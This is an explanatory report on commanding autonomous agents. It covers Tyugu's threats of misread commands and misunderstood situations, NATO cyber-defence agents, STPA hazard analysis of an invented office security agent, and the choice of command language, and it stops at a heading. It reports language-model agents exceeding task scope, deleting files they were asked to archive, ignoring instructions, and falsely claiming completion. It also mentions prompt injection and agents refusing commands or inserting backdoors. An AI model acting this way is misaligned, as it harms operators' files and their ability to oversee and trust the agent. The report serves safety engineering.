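# Command and control of autonomous agents: misinterpreted commands, misunderstood situations and unexpected behaviour

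## Commanding an agent that plans for itself

An autonomous agent is software that observes its surroundings, chooses its own actions and carries them out in pursuit of a goal. Its operator is the person or control system entitled to command it. Command and control covers everything the operator does to direct the agent and keep it on course. The subject grew out of military research on cyber defence, but it now also concerns anyone who lets an agent work on a company's servers or files.

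Salmond, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Cyber C2*, describe military command as expressing intent and exercising authority, and control as executing, monitoring and correcting an operation against that intent. Cybersecurity specialists use the abbreviation for command and control, C2, more narrowly, to mean the techniques an attacker uses to communicate with machines they have broken into. For software agents the two senses overlap, because the commander's authority reaches the agent only through a technical link. The command channel is the whole path by which commands reach the agent and reports come back.

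Enn Tyugu, a computer scientist at Tallinn University of Technology, wrote about offensive and defensive cyber weapons in a 2012 paper for the International Conference on Cyber Conflict. He expected them to become intelligent enough to make decisions and plan their own actions, and he asked whether their owners could then keep control of them.

### The control loop

Tyugu started from a loop with four elements. Control produces behaviour, behaviour has effects, the effects change the situation, and information about the situation goes back to control, which adjusts the next round of behaviour.

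In an invented example, an agent guards an office's 200 workstations against malicious software. It accepts six commands: SCAN a workstation, ISOLATE it from the network, RESTORE its connection, REPORT, PAUSE (start nothing new) and STOP (enter a safe state that the designers defined in advance). The agent's scope, meaning the systems it may touch and the actions it may take on them, is limited to scanning, disconnecting and reconnecting these 200 machines.

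Suppose the operator sends ISOLATE for workstation 17. The agent's behaviour is to close the machine's network port, and the effect is that workstation 17 can no longer reach its neighbours. A new reading of the network traffic then provides the situation information. If suspicious traffic continues from somewhere else, the operator or the agent has more to do.

A thermostat runs on the same loop. In classical control of this kind, the situation information is a set of sensor values, such as a temperature. Tyugu pointed out that in a military operation, by contrast, understanding the situation can be a difficult intellectual problem. The same is true of the office network, where heavy traffic from one machine may mean data theft or merely a backup.

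### From a botnet to an agent with goals

Tyugu contrasted agents that plan for themselves with botnets, which are collections of infected computers that carry out orders from a central server. His example was Golden Cash, which security researchers uncovered in 2009. A visitor to a compromised website unknowingly downloaded a malicious program, which reported to the Golden Cash server. The server first instructed it to install a tool for stealing the passwords of file-transfer accounts. The operators then auctioned access to the infected machine. The business was elaborate, but each bot did little more than carry out the next instruction.

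Software this passive carries out commands from whoever controls the server. In 2011 a US court order allowed the Internet Systems Consortium, working with the FBI, to take over the servers of another botnet, Coreflood, and send shutdown commands to the infected computers, which the bots carried out. Tyugu saw this as a demonstration of how easily an opponent can take over command servers.

The operator gives an intelligent agent general goals and some initial commands, and the agent works out the specific goals and the detailed plan. In the office, the standing goal might be to keep all 200 workstations clean and available for work. The agent decides which machine to examine next and whether to disconnect a machine during the working day.

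Armies have long commanded people in this way. Salmond and colleagues explain that under what Australian doctrine calls mission command, a superior states the intention, the required result, the resources and the constraints, and the subordinate decides how to achieve the result. They add that training makes a group of individuals predictable enough for one commander to direct. An agent has not trained with its operator in this way, so its designers must already have supplied, by other means, whatever the operator leaves unsaid. Alberts (2017) writes in *Agility, Automation, and Autonomy* that whoever designs or operates an autonomous system delegates decision rights to it, and that the consequences of these delegations are not well understood.

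### Beliefs, desires, intentions and reflection

Tyugu used a scheme from computer science to describe what happens between a goal and an action. The scheme, which is based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of practical reasoning, separates an agent's picture of the situation from its planning.

- A belief is something the agent takes to be true. Example: workstation 17 carries malicious software.
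- A desire is a situation the agent is meant to bring about. Example: all 200 workstations are clean and in use.
- An intention is a goal the agent has decided to pursue now. Example: disconnect workstation 17 before examining any other machine.

An agent's goals arise from the difference between the situation it believes it is in and the situation it is meant to bring about. Once the agent has selected a goal, it either takes a plan from a library or builds a new one from its beliefs.

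Reflection is an agent's use of information about itself. In the simpler form, which Tyugu called procedural, a program reads data about its own state and changes its operation accordingly. In declarative reflection, the agent plans with a model of its surroundings that includes a model of itself. For example, the office agent's model of itself includes the fact that it can scan ten machines at once, so it plans the 200 scans in twenty batches.

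Tyugu warned that these terms are anthropomorphic and that the laws of human behaviour do not automatically apply to agents. For engineering purposes, two plainer terms are mostly enough. The situation model is what the agent takes to be true of its surroundings and itself. The internal state is everything inside the agent that affects its next action, including its goals, priorities and memory. Two copies of the office agent can receive the same command and act differently because their internal states differ, so a designer cannot judge a command by its wording alone.

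### Three threats

An agent's partial independence makes its behaviour harder to predict, and Tyugu derived three threats from this.

Tyugu thought misinterpretation of commands might be the most common threat and, in principle, the easiest to avoid. It arises when designers have not sufficiently verified the command language, which in the simplest case is a communication protocol (a set of rules for exchanging messages). He recommended verifying the protocol and keeping the language as simple as possible.

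The safest choice on this view is a fixed-format message, a command with set fields whose values come from a stated list or range. In the office, one field would hold one of the six commands and another a number from 1 to 200. The alternative Tyugu had in mind was an agent communication language, a formal language in which each message specifies its type (such as a request or a refusal) and its content. Such a language can express more, but the sender and receiver may interpret the same content differently. An order to isolate "the machines in accounting" will work as intended only if both sides have the same list of those machines.

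**Misunderstanding of a situation.** Tyugu considered this failure difficult to avoid because the agent works in an environment that is complex or even unknown to its designers. A single network can contain different operating systems, software platforms and protocols. For example, the office agent might mistake a nightly backup, which copies thousands of files from one workstation, for theft and disconnect the machine. This could happen even if every command were correct and the protocol were flawless.

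Tyugu's first remedy was to restrict the agent's environment by letting it operate only on known platforms. He also called for better situation awareness, which designers should verify, or at least test carefully, for safety. An adversary can also exploit poor situation awareness. Iran reportedly captured a US surveillance drone, the RQ-170 Sentinel, in 2011, and Tyugu cited as possible the argument that false GPS data had misled its control system. If so, the attackers misled the drone about its position without needing to forge a command.

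Tyugu used the phrase **"unexpected emotions"** to refer to an agent's priorities. The phrase is misleading today, and Tyugu said that agents have no emotions. An agent must rank its possible actions so that it does the urgent and important ones first, and it can rank them wrongly, for example by giving a false alarm the highest priority. He compared this to a person who panics. The office agent might spend an hour on a harmless printer fault while a real infection spreads to thirty machines.

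Tyugu called it a complex task to foresee every combination that may arise when an agent sets priorities from its analysis of a situation, and he offered a simple model of how groups of priorities might move together. He gave no remedy specific to this threat. The closest he came was his general advice that all intelligent cyber weapons should be strictly constrained in their behaviour and carefully tested.

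A year later, *Situation awareness and control errors of cyber weapons* (Tyugu, 2013) added an analysis of known cases of misbehaviour to Tyugu's predictions. Its summary of the risks lists only two causes, misunderstood commands and misinterpreted situations, and no longer includes wrong priorities as a separate cause. The earlier, longer list is more useful to a designer, because an agent can understand its command and judge the facts correctly but still attend to the wrong thing first.

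### Lost contact and unwanted coalitions

Another danger in the 2012 paper is loss of contact with agents already at work. An agent that plans for itself may keep pursuing a goal after commands stop arriving, even if the operator has since abandoned that goal. Tyugu suggested sending emergency messages to all agents at once and building in means of forced destruction, with self-destruction after a long silence as another option.

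The other danger is that agents form coalitions nobody wanted. Tyugu expected agents to work mostly in groups, negotiating how to achieve a commander's general goals. This weakens control over each agent, and human controllers see only part of the communication between agents. Two office agents, one responsible for security and one for keeping services available, could settle on a compromise that neither operator would have approved. Tyugu again proposed selecting constraints carefully. He also described a scenario set in 2045 in which agents start a cyber conflict on their own initiative, but he presented it as a warning and did not think such scenarios very probable.

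### Verified protocols and unverified agents

Tyugu required designers to guarantee appropriate control under any circumstances, but he also wrote that it is "practically impossible" to use formal methods (mathematical proof and exhaustive checking) to verify that intelligent cyber weapons are safe for their users. Strict constraints do not remove the difficulty, because on his account nobody can verify that the agents obey them. He also wanted designers to verify the command protocol, which he noted computer science supports, although the task remains complicated.

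The two claims about verification can both be true. A protocol with six commands has a limited number of states, and model checking can cover them all by automatically searching every reachable state of a formal model for a violation of a stated property. But an agent's plans depend on its environment, and designers cannot list every situation that might arise there. It is still unclear how much safety a verified exchange of messages provides when the agent receiving them is unverified, and how much of that agent's behaviour designers could verify if they restricted it.

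### How NATO took up the problem

In 2016 NATO set up a research group on autonomous agents for cyber defence, chaired by Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*, Kott (2018) expected that human control would often be impossible, because an agent on a military vehicle may have to work through enemy jamming or radio silence, and the soldiers nearby will have neither the time nor the skills to defend the vehicle's computers.

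Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, require that a controller be able to observe, direct and modify the agent when circumstances permit. Otherwise, they rely on rules of engagement, which allow destructive actions such as deleting software only on the computer where the agent resides. They accept that the agent may break the computer it defends, a risk that an office with 200 workstations would probably not accept, because they weigh it against the death or destruction that an enemy could cause if the agent did nothing.

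Tyugu had treated lost contact as an emergency. For the NATO group it was an ordinary condition of work, and the participants in its 2017 workshop in Prague tried to match the agent's freedom to the state of the link. Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, describe four levels:

- reflex routines, which the operator cannot override;
- prepared routines with default actions, which the operator knows in advance and can override when communications allow;
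- joint procedures, in which the agent must wait for outside information before it acts;
- delegation, in which the agent passes a task that it cannot handle to another agent or to a human.

The workshop report also records a disagreement about constraints. Some researchers wanted to design in boundaries from the start, while others wanted to leave the learning mechanism free until simulation had shown what solutions it might discover. The report's chapter on preventing harmful behaviour treats restricting the agent as the first design decision, but notes that a restricted agent may fail to meet the need it was built to meet.

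### Commands in ordinary prose

Tyugu's ranking of the threats assumes that a designer chooses the command language. Many operators now type commands in ordinary English to agents that run on language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text in reply. A surrounding program, the harness, executes the actions that the model proposes and returns the results to it. These commands have no fixed fields or list of permitted values, so misinterpretation, the threat that was easiest to avoid in principle, becomes a daily problem.

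Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured what happens when such commands leave something out. They built 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or restarting a service. They worded each task in 32 ways, keeping the environment and the correct action the same. The agents ran without asking for confirmation of each action. When an agent acted, it touched the wrong object or exceeded the necessary scope in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of cases, depending on the model and harness. Across all runs, including those where the agent did nothing, the share was 27 to 46 per cent.

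Of the details a command could omit, the target mattered most. When the agents acted, they did so correctly and within bounds in 67.9 per cent of runs if the command named a unique object, but in 8.6 per cent if the description was at its vaguest. Even with no doubt about the target, almost a third of the actions went wrong. The agents also acted about as often on shared or production systems (64.0 per cent of runs) as on contained ones (65.5 per cent). The possible damage hardly affected the decision to act, which resembles Tyugu's problem of priorities.

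An agent can also mistake the kind of message it has received. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, includes cases in which an agent takes a feasibility question, a request for a draft or a list of candidates as permission to act. If an operator asks the office agent whether workstation 17 could be taken off the network, the agent should answer the question and leave the machine connected.

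*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 76 of them the model pursued the wrong goal, for instance by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. In 50 it went beyond the scope of the task, and in 56 it did not follow explicit instructions. These categories overlap. In half of the 56 cases, the harness had dropped the instruction from the model's working text when it shortened a long session, so an agent can receive a command correctly and still lose it later. Because the reports cover only incidents that somebody chose to publish, they don't show how often agents fail.

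A further 21 reports involved prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text it reads for a command. An attacker can take control of a botnet by taking over its server, but may need only to leave a sentence in a web page or project file to command an agent that reads it.

Ji and colleagues tested three models, two of them small, and stronger models may do better. But *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for software coding agents, still finds pervasive hidden misbehaviour in state-of-the-art systems, in addition to failures at the task. Its tool for supporting and limiting the agents' actions reduced average misbehaviour by up to 52 per cent without lowering task performance.

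## Listing the ways a command can go wrong

Safety engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find possible failures before a system starts work. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in *STPA Handbook* that the method is for systems that can cause an accident even when every part works as designed. In one of their examples, a Navy pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft in front, as instructed, and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software could substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the way of the dummy, so the software fired a live missile instead.

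### The six commands

The analysis needs a settled list of commands. In the final design of the office agent, OBSERVE replaces SCAN, RELEASE replaces RESTORE, and LIMIT replaces PAUSE. LIMIT slows a workstation's traffic without cutting it off, and the design expands the agent's scope accordingly. Each message has one field for the command and, where needed, others for its details.

| Command | Other fields | Intended effect |
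|---|---|---|
| OBSERVE | workstation (1–200); minutes (1–60) | Scan the machine and record its network traffic |
| ISOLATE | workstation | Close the machine's network port until a RELEASE |
| RELEASE | workstation | Open the port and lift any limit on traffic |
| LIMIT | workstation; percentage of normal speed (10–90); minutes (1–480) | Slow the machine's traffic for the stated time |
| REPORT | workstation, or 0 for all | Send the operator the state of the machine, as the agent has it, and the agent's recent actions |
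| STOP | none | Start nothing new and enter the safe state |

The agent can also observe, isolate, release and limit machines on its own initiative.

### Losses, hazards and the control loop

STPA starts from losses, which are outcomes that the system's stakeholders will not accept. The office has two: someone steals or destroys its data (L1), or its staff cannot work (L2).

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. Leveson and Thomas keep the two apart because designers control only part of what leads to a loss. At a nuclear plant they can prevent a release of radioactive material, but they cannot choose the wind. The office has three hazards:

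- H1: an infected workstation can reach other machines (L1, L2).
- H2: a clean workstation has no network connection, or a needlessly slow one (L2).
- H3: the agent keeps acting when it should have stopped (L1, L2).

Each hazard implies a constraint. For H1, the constraint is that an infected workstation must not be able to reach other machines. The list of hazards leaves out causes, such as an out-of-date virus scanner, which is a possible cause of H1, because naming causes this early makes it easy to overlook others.

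The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. The diagram for the office has two loops, one above the other. In the upper loop, the operator commands the agent and reads its reports. In the lower loop, the agent opens, closes and slows network connections and reads the scans and traffic records that come back. The agent therefore both controls and is controlled, like the automation between an aircraft's pilots and its brakes.

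Every controller in the drawing has a model of what it controls and a procedure for choosing its next action. For the agent, these are the situation model and the decision procedure, and for the operator, they are a mental picture of the network and a set of written instructions.

An arrow in the drawing means only that a message can travel that way, not that the receiver will obey. The drawing can still expose a flaw before the main analysis begins. For instance, if a technician can open network ports by hand, the ports have two controllers, and the agent needs some way to learn what the technician has done.

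### Twenty-four questions

The third step takes each command in turn. How could it lead to a hazard if the controller does not give it, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or keeps it up too long? For the operator's six commands, the answers might be these:

| Command | Not given | Given wrongly | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon or kept up too long |
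|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBSERVE | An infection goes unnoticed | The scan slows a machine in heavy use | The malicious software has already erased its traces | The recording ends before the nightly theft begins |
| ISOLATE | An infected machine stays connected | A clean machine loses its connection | The infection has already spread | – |
| RELEASE | A clean machine stays cut off | An infected machine rejoins the network | The machine rejoins before cleaning is complete | – |
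| LIMIT | A theft of data runs at full speed | The limit is too loose to hinder a theft, or too tight for work | The transfer is already over | The limit ends during a theft, or outlasts the suspicion |
| REPORT | The operator relies on an old picture | The operator reads the state of the wrong machine | The report precedes a change already under way | – |
| STOP | The agent goes on disconnecting clean machines | The agent stops during a real infection | STOP overtakes an ISOLATE, which the agent then ignores | – |

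The last question applies only to OBSERVE and LIMIT because the other four commands have no duration. That leaves 20 of the 24 questions. Leveson and Thomas advise checking every blank. An ISOLATE can last too long, but a separate command ends it, so the fault appears in the table as a missing or late RELEASE.

A full entry states who gives the command, which command it is, how it goes wrong, in what circumstances, and which hazard follows, such as "The operator sends RELEASE while malicious software is still on the workstation (H1)". "The operator sends RELEASE in the belief that the workstation is clean" is not a full entry, because a mistaken belief is a cause and belongs to the next step. An entry stays on the list even when a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may fail.

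Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete". The categories cover the ways a command can go wrong, but analysts still have to identify the circumstances in which it could do so. For example, a RELEASE command might usually be harmless but be dangerous halfway through a software update. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, accept that no hazard analysis method, including STPA, can guarantee that it will find every hazard.

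The agent's own actions need the same analysis. It can examine, disconnect, reconnect or slow a machine without an order, which gives 16 questions for the lower loop.

### From an unsafe command to a requirement

The fourth step is to find out why a controller might give an unsafe command, and why a safe command might have the wrong effect or no effect.

A RELEASE command can cause harm if it arrives in the wrong order. Suppose the operator sends RELEASE for workstation 17 after a clean scan, then sends ISOLATE a minute later in response to a new alert. RELEASE is delayed in a queue, so the agent receives ISOLATE first. It carries out both commands in the order they arrive, which puts an infected machine back on the network (H1). The operator and the agent have both acted correctly, and the error comes from the delay in delivering the first message.

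The agent must not carry out a RELEASE that the operator sent before the latest ISOLATE for the same workstation. How the agent determines the order is a separate design decision. Leveson and Thomas recommend stating the requirement first, because naming a solution too early can lead designers to overlook a better one.

The second case is a STOP that the operator never sends. The agent has begun disconnecting clean machines on its own initiative, one every few minutes (H2, H3). Working backwards, the analyst finds that the operator believes the agent is idle, because the last report is an hour old and the agent sends reports only on request. The design does not give the operator the feedback needed to decide when to stop the agent. The resulting requirement is that the agent inform the operator of every disconnection it makes without an order, within a fixed number of seconds.

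The same entry can have another cause. The operator may see the disconnections, but the written instructions do not say how many justify a STOP. More feedback would not help here, and the instructions need changing. In the later teaching material *Developing STPA Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) sorts such scenarios into four classes and has the analyst outline all four before refining any. This makes it harder to stop at the first plausible cause.

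### Where the three threats fit

Tyugu's three threats all appear among these causes. Misinterpreted commands belong mainly to the path from operator to agent, misunderstood situations to the situation model, and wrong priorities to the decision procedure. Leveson and Thomas describe a clear case of a wrong situation model, the Mars Polar Lander. Its software mistook false sensor signals from the unfolding legs for a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

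The match is loose in places. An agent can misread a command that arrived intact. If the network loses a command, the path has failed but nobody has misinterpreted anything. Where a cause appears also depends on how the loop is drawn. Barrett and colleagues list as one cause an AI that ranks its goals differently from what its designers intended and ignores commands that do not fit the ranking. They place this under the controlled process because their controller is a human. In the office's lower loop, where the agent is the controller, it would be a fault in the decision procedure.

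Several causes fall outside the three threats:

- **The command itself is a mistake.** An alert names a network address that belonged to workstation 17 yesterday and belongs to workstation 71 today. The operator orders ISOLATE for 17. The agent understands the order perfectly and disconnects a clean machine.
- **The operator holds back.** Barrett and colleagues describe controllers who see that they should shut a system down but depend on it too much to do so, and others who are simply slower than the AI.
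- **Two controllers disagree.** The technician opens a port that the agent has just closed.
- **The action has no effect.** The agent closes the network port of a laptop, which then switches to the office's wireless network.

For security, the analyst also considers whether an adversary could bring about each cause, for example by forging a command or blocking a report.

The mistaken command raises the question of whether the agent should ever refuse an order. Leveson and Thomas point out that designers may not want a system to obey every command, since disobedience sometimes prevents a loss. But an agent that can refuse a mistaken ISOLATE can also refuse a correct one when its own situation model is wrong. Barrett and colleagues list both refusal by an AI that understands the system's objectives better than its controller does and refusal by an AI that pursues its own goals. An operator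 may be unable to tell them apart. In the office, it would be reasonable to let the agent query an ISOLATE but not a STOP.

### STPA applied to language-model agents

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to the user's colleagues.

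They listed the people affected, used what each of them values to identify possible losses, and derived two requirements. Notification emails must contain only essential details, and the other attendees must be notified promptly of every change to an event. They then rewrote the requirements as rules on the flow of data and the order of actions, which a program outside the agent would enforce. The rules block some flows, require others, allow some without confirmation, and refer doubtful cases to the user.

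An automatic search of a formal model of this arrangement found leaks only when the rules were absent. The result is preliminary because the search covered sequences of limited length in a model with three tools, and the enforcing program had not yet been built. The researchers' description also goes from losses to requirements without a control-loop diagram or the four questions. They found the danger of a late notice by considering what attendees value, but another analyst might have missed it.

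Barrett and colleagues produced a list of prompts for finding causes and tried it on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats for bomb threats. They cite a 2025 study by Simon Mylius, who applied STPA to an AI coding agent that might insert backdoors and found that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. Their own list leaves out systems with several agents, AI systems that act as controllers, and people who try to subvert control. It therefore helps with the office's upper loop, but not with the agent's control of the workstations.

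Designers can check such tables against records of real failures. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) identifies 547 genuine safety failures among 16,586 problem reports about coding tools, nearly 60 per cent of them of high or critical severity. The severe cases often involved unauthorised changes, failures to halt safely and misleading claims that a task was complete. The office table covers the first two, under wrong actions and STOP. A false claim of completion is harder to find there because it is a fault in the feedback. It emerges only when the analyst looks for causes, so a designer who stops after the 24 questions could miss it.

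Designers may want a language model to fill in the tables. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool. The hazards it identifies include model calls missing from the log, a report sent with unresolved validation errors, and a system description that has been tampered with and influences the analysis.

### Ranking the results

The office's list has more than 30 entries, counting the agent's own actions. The simplest way to rank them, from Leveson and Thomas, is to order the losses by importance and rank each entry by the losses it can lead to. This does not distinguish a disconnection that affects one person from one that affects 200.

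The report of the 2017 NATO workshop by Kott and colleagues compares need, impact and reach. Need depends on the value of the mission. Impact is the harm that a system can do unintentionally, and reach is how far that harm extends. For a weapon, impact is the damage it can cause and reach is its range. The designer must weigh the need against the possible impact, and reach must not exceed what the need justifies.

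By this comparison, a RELEASE for an infected workstation ranks first in the office. It gives one person a working connection, while the infection can reach 199 other machines and destroy their data. A missing STOP comes next, since the agent could cut off the whole office for no benefit. A mistaken ISOLATE ranks lower because it affects one machine, unless that machine runs the payroll. A faulty REPORT touches no machine directly, but ranking it last would be misleading because the operator may send any of the other commands based on it.

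The workshop report has no scale for reach, impact or need, and no rule for weighing them against each other. Somebody in the office must still decide how many lost working hours are as bad as one stolen customer file. Kott and colleagues also concede that risk is harder to define for an agent on a network, where the impact may extend to every connected device. They mention Stuxnet, a computer worm that was built for a specific target but spread to the outside world.

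Neither method estimates how often a failure will occur. STPA leaves likelihood out on purpose, and Leveson and Thomas argue that people are very bad at judging the probability of unusual events. They found that engineers on real projects had dismissed hazards as marginal or extremely unlikely even though the hazards could arise in plausible ways.

*STPA Guide*, which Berger wrote for the Finnish research centre VTT, includes optional extensions to the method and covers the Risk Priority Number. Engineers commonly calculate this number by multiplying ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. For an agent that has never been in service, the frequency rating would be a guess, and the product would be no more reliable than that guess.

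## Choosing the language in which commands are given

The analysis of the six commands assumed that the agent interprets ISOLATE as the operator meant it. Whether it does depends largely on the language the designer chooses. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) describes this choice as a trade-off. A small language can give each word an exact meaning, but the sender can express little in it. A broad language lets the sender explain and rephrase, but the receiver may still end up with a different idea.

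Burgess adds that a receiver can misunderstand even a small language unless both sides have agreed on the same version. The office agent once had a PAUSE command, which the final design replaced with LIMIT. If an operator's console still sends PAUSE, the agent should reject the command, so every message needs a field for the version of the command list.

### One order, eight readings

At ten in the evening, scans have confirmed malicious software on workstations 17, 42 and 96. Nine other machines have raised alerts that nobody has examined. The operator wants the agent to "isolate the infected machines until morning". Each part of the order has at least two readings:

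- "Infected" can mean the three confirmed machines or all twelve under suspicion.
- "Isolate" can mean no network connection at all, or no contact with other workstations while a link to the repair server stays open.
- "Until morning" can mean until 07:00, or until a technician has come in and looked.

The order therefore has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible readings. Under one, nine possibly infected machines stay connected all night, and under another, twelve people arrive at work and cannot log in. If it is also unclear whether the order covers machines that become infected after ten o'clock, there are 16 readings.

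The designer can choose among four kinds of language for this order.

| Language | The order in that language | What the operator can express | Where ambiguity enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-format messages | ISOLATE 17, ISOLATE 42, ISOLATE 96 | Only the listed commands and values | Before sending, when the operator turns a wish into numbers |
| Restricted grammar | Isolate; workstations confirmed infected at 22:00; from now; until 07:00; to protect payroll | Combinations of defined words in set positions | In the definitions of words such as "confirmed" |
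| Agent communication language | A request with the content "every infected workstation is isolated until morning", in logical notation | Anything the notation allows, and whether it is a request, a question or a statement | In the terms of the content, and in what a request obliges the receiver to do |
| Ordinary prose | "Isolate the infected machines until morning" | Almost anything | In every phrase, and in whatever the operator leaves out |

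### Fixed-format messages

If all values are whole numbers, the office's six commands allow 7,788,602 different messages, nearly all of them variants of LIMIT. A simple program can check arriving messages against the permitted ranges and reject any that don't fit.

The operator must decide which machines count as infected before sending a command. The agent can no longer misread "infected", but the operator can still choose the wrong machines. The operator also cannot express "until morning", because an ISOLATE lasts until a RELEASE, so somebody has to send three RELEASE commands the next day. In this case, it is safer not to add an end time to ISOLATE, although doing so would be easy. An infected machine would then rejoin the network with nobody looking, which is the error that ranked first among the office's risks.

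A formal language does not catch every mistake. In 1988 Soviet controllers lost the space probe Phobos 1 on its way to Mars after somebody left one character out of a long series of commands. The faulty series triggered a ground-test routine that engineers had left in the probe's computer, and this routine switched off the system that controlled the probe's orientation. The solar panels turned away from the Sun and the batteries ran down.

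The probe's computer accepted the command because the slip had turned one valid command into another. Similarly, an operator who types 71 instead of 17 may replace one valid entry with another. Designers can reduce this risk by removing commands that nobody should use in service and ensuring that no single wrong character can produce a dangerous command. They can also have the agent repeat the command back before acting.

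### Restricted grammars

A restricted grammar allows more than a fixed list of messages but far less than ordinary speech. Aviation radio phraseology is a mild form of it, and one of its rules was a response to a disaster. On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife, and 583 people died. The controller had given the KLM crew a route to fly after departure, in a message that contained the word "takeoff" but did not give permission to take off. As the aircraft began to roll, the first officer radioed, "We are now at takeoff." The controller took this to mean that the aircraft was waiting in position.

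Aviation authorities afterwards reserved the word "takeoff" for giving or cancelling permission to take off. In every other case, pilots and controllers say "departure". Ambiguous wording was only one cause of the accident, along with fog and two overlapping radio calls that blocked part of the exchange. The rule is still a good example of a small restriction, because it limits one dangerous word to a single use and leaves the rest of the language alone.

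Military battle management languages are for orders that human staff, simulators and robots must all be able to process. An order has set positions for who gives it, who carries it out, the action, the place, the time and the reason, and each position accepts only words from a defined vocabulary. C2SIM, a standard that the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization approved in 2020, gives command systems and simulators a common data model for orders, reports and the starting situation.

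In the office, such a grammar would let the operator describe a group of machines instead of listing them. This works only if the vocabulary defines each term so that both the operator and the agent can check whether it applies. For example, "confirmed infected" might mean that a scan less than an hour old found malicious software. The operator and the agent must also have the same scan records.

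Unlike a list of numbers, a description can match more machines than the operator expects. For example, the operator may expect "confirmed infected" to match three machines when a faulty scanner has marked 150. The agent should therefore report the number of matching machines before it acts.

### Agent communication languages and the problem of meaning

Agent communication languages were an attempt to let software from different makers cooperate. The first to spread widely was the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), which grew out of US defence research. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) later published a standard called FIPA-ACL. *CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that FIPA defined 22 kinds of message, while KQML let communities agree on new ones.

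Both languages separate the type of message from its content, so "Workstation 17 is isolated" can be the content of a statement, a request or a question. This separation comes from speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language that treats utterances as actions.

FIPA then had to define what each kind of message means, and it did so in terms of what the sender believes and intends. An agent that informs another of something must believe it, must intend the other to believe it, and must not think that the other already believes it. The office agent would therefore break the definition if, as a precaution, it told the operator a second time that workstation 17 is isolated.

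More basically, nobody can check from outside whether an agent follows the definitions. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, calls this the problem of conformance testing, which is to determine whether a program respects a language's defined meaning whenever it sends a message. Checking the form of a message is trivial, but FIPA's definitions refer to beliefs and intentions, and Wooldridge points out that nobody knows how to attribute such states to an arbitrary program. A customer therefore cannot refute a manufacturer's claim that its agent believes what it sends.

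Wooldridge's solution replaces belief with a kind of knowledge that an analyst can work out from the program. An agent's own state is its place in its program and the contents of its memory. The agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation that can arise with the agent in its current state. It may send an "inform" message only about facts it knows in this sense.

Suppose the office agent reports that the port of workstation 17 is closed. If only the agent can open ports, and its memory records that it closed this one, then the port is closed in every situation that fits its memory, and the report conforms to the language. But if a technician can open the port by hand without the agent noticing, the port could be open even though the agent's memory is the same. The agent then does not know that the port is closed and may only report that it closed the port at 22:00. Even designers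 who never adopt Wooldridge's language can use this definition to find reports that the agent is not in a position to make.

The method requires access to the program and a description of all its possible states. A language model does not come with such a description. Wooldridge also presented the language as a proof of concept and assumed that a sender waits until the receiver has taken the message.

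### Public commitments instead of private beliefs

In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh objects to the reliance on mental states in principle as well as in practice, because communication is public and its meaning should not depend on private beliefs. At an auction, for example, a raised hand counts as a bid whatever the bidder intended. Singh therefore defines messages by the commitments they create between the parties, who belong to a group whose rules apply to both.

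| Message | Who is committed | To what |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Sender | The content is true |
| Request | Receiver, once it accepts | The content will come about |
| Promise | Sender | The content will come about |
| Permit | Sender | The content may come about |
| Forbid | Receiver | The content will not come about |

A sender also makes a claim about its own standing. Someone who sends a request claims that the receiver has already agreed to accept such requests, and someone who forbids an action claims the authority to do so. A receiver whose role obliges it to comply does not need to accept each request separately. In the office, the agent's role commits it to carry out a STOP from the operator but not one from a visitor's laptop. The agent still needs authentication to tell who sent the message.

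Anyone with the message log and the network records can check whether the agent kept its commitments, without access to its program. However, Singh's basic definition of a request commits the receiver only to bring about what was requested eventually, so a finite log can never prove that the receiver broke that commitment. The office has to add a deadline, for example that the port must be closed within five seconds.

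Public commitments also do not prevent harm. Singh accepts that an agent can break any commitment, and adds rules for what happens then. This may be enough in commerce, where the injured party can claim compensation. But an office that could lose its customer files needs a way to prevent the loss as well as a record of who was at fault.

Singh's criticism of general-purpose languages has held up better than the languages themselves. *Agent Communication*, a set of teaching slides by Chopra and Singh (2012), observes that standard message meanings are rarely adequate, so developers add further meanings and leave them undocumented. It recommends message types made for the application, with meanings based on commitments. The office's six commands fit this advice if the designers write down what each one commits the agent to.

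How much has to be agreed depends on who runs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems under one organisation, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no governing authority. The office controls both ends of its command channel, so it can decide what "isolated" means. If its agent had to deal with a supplier's agent, neither company could inspect the other's program, so commitments that both could observe would be far more useful.

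### Limiting what a message can do to its reader

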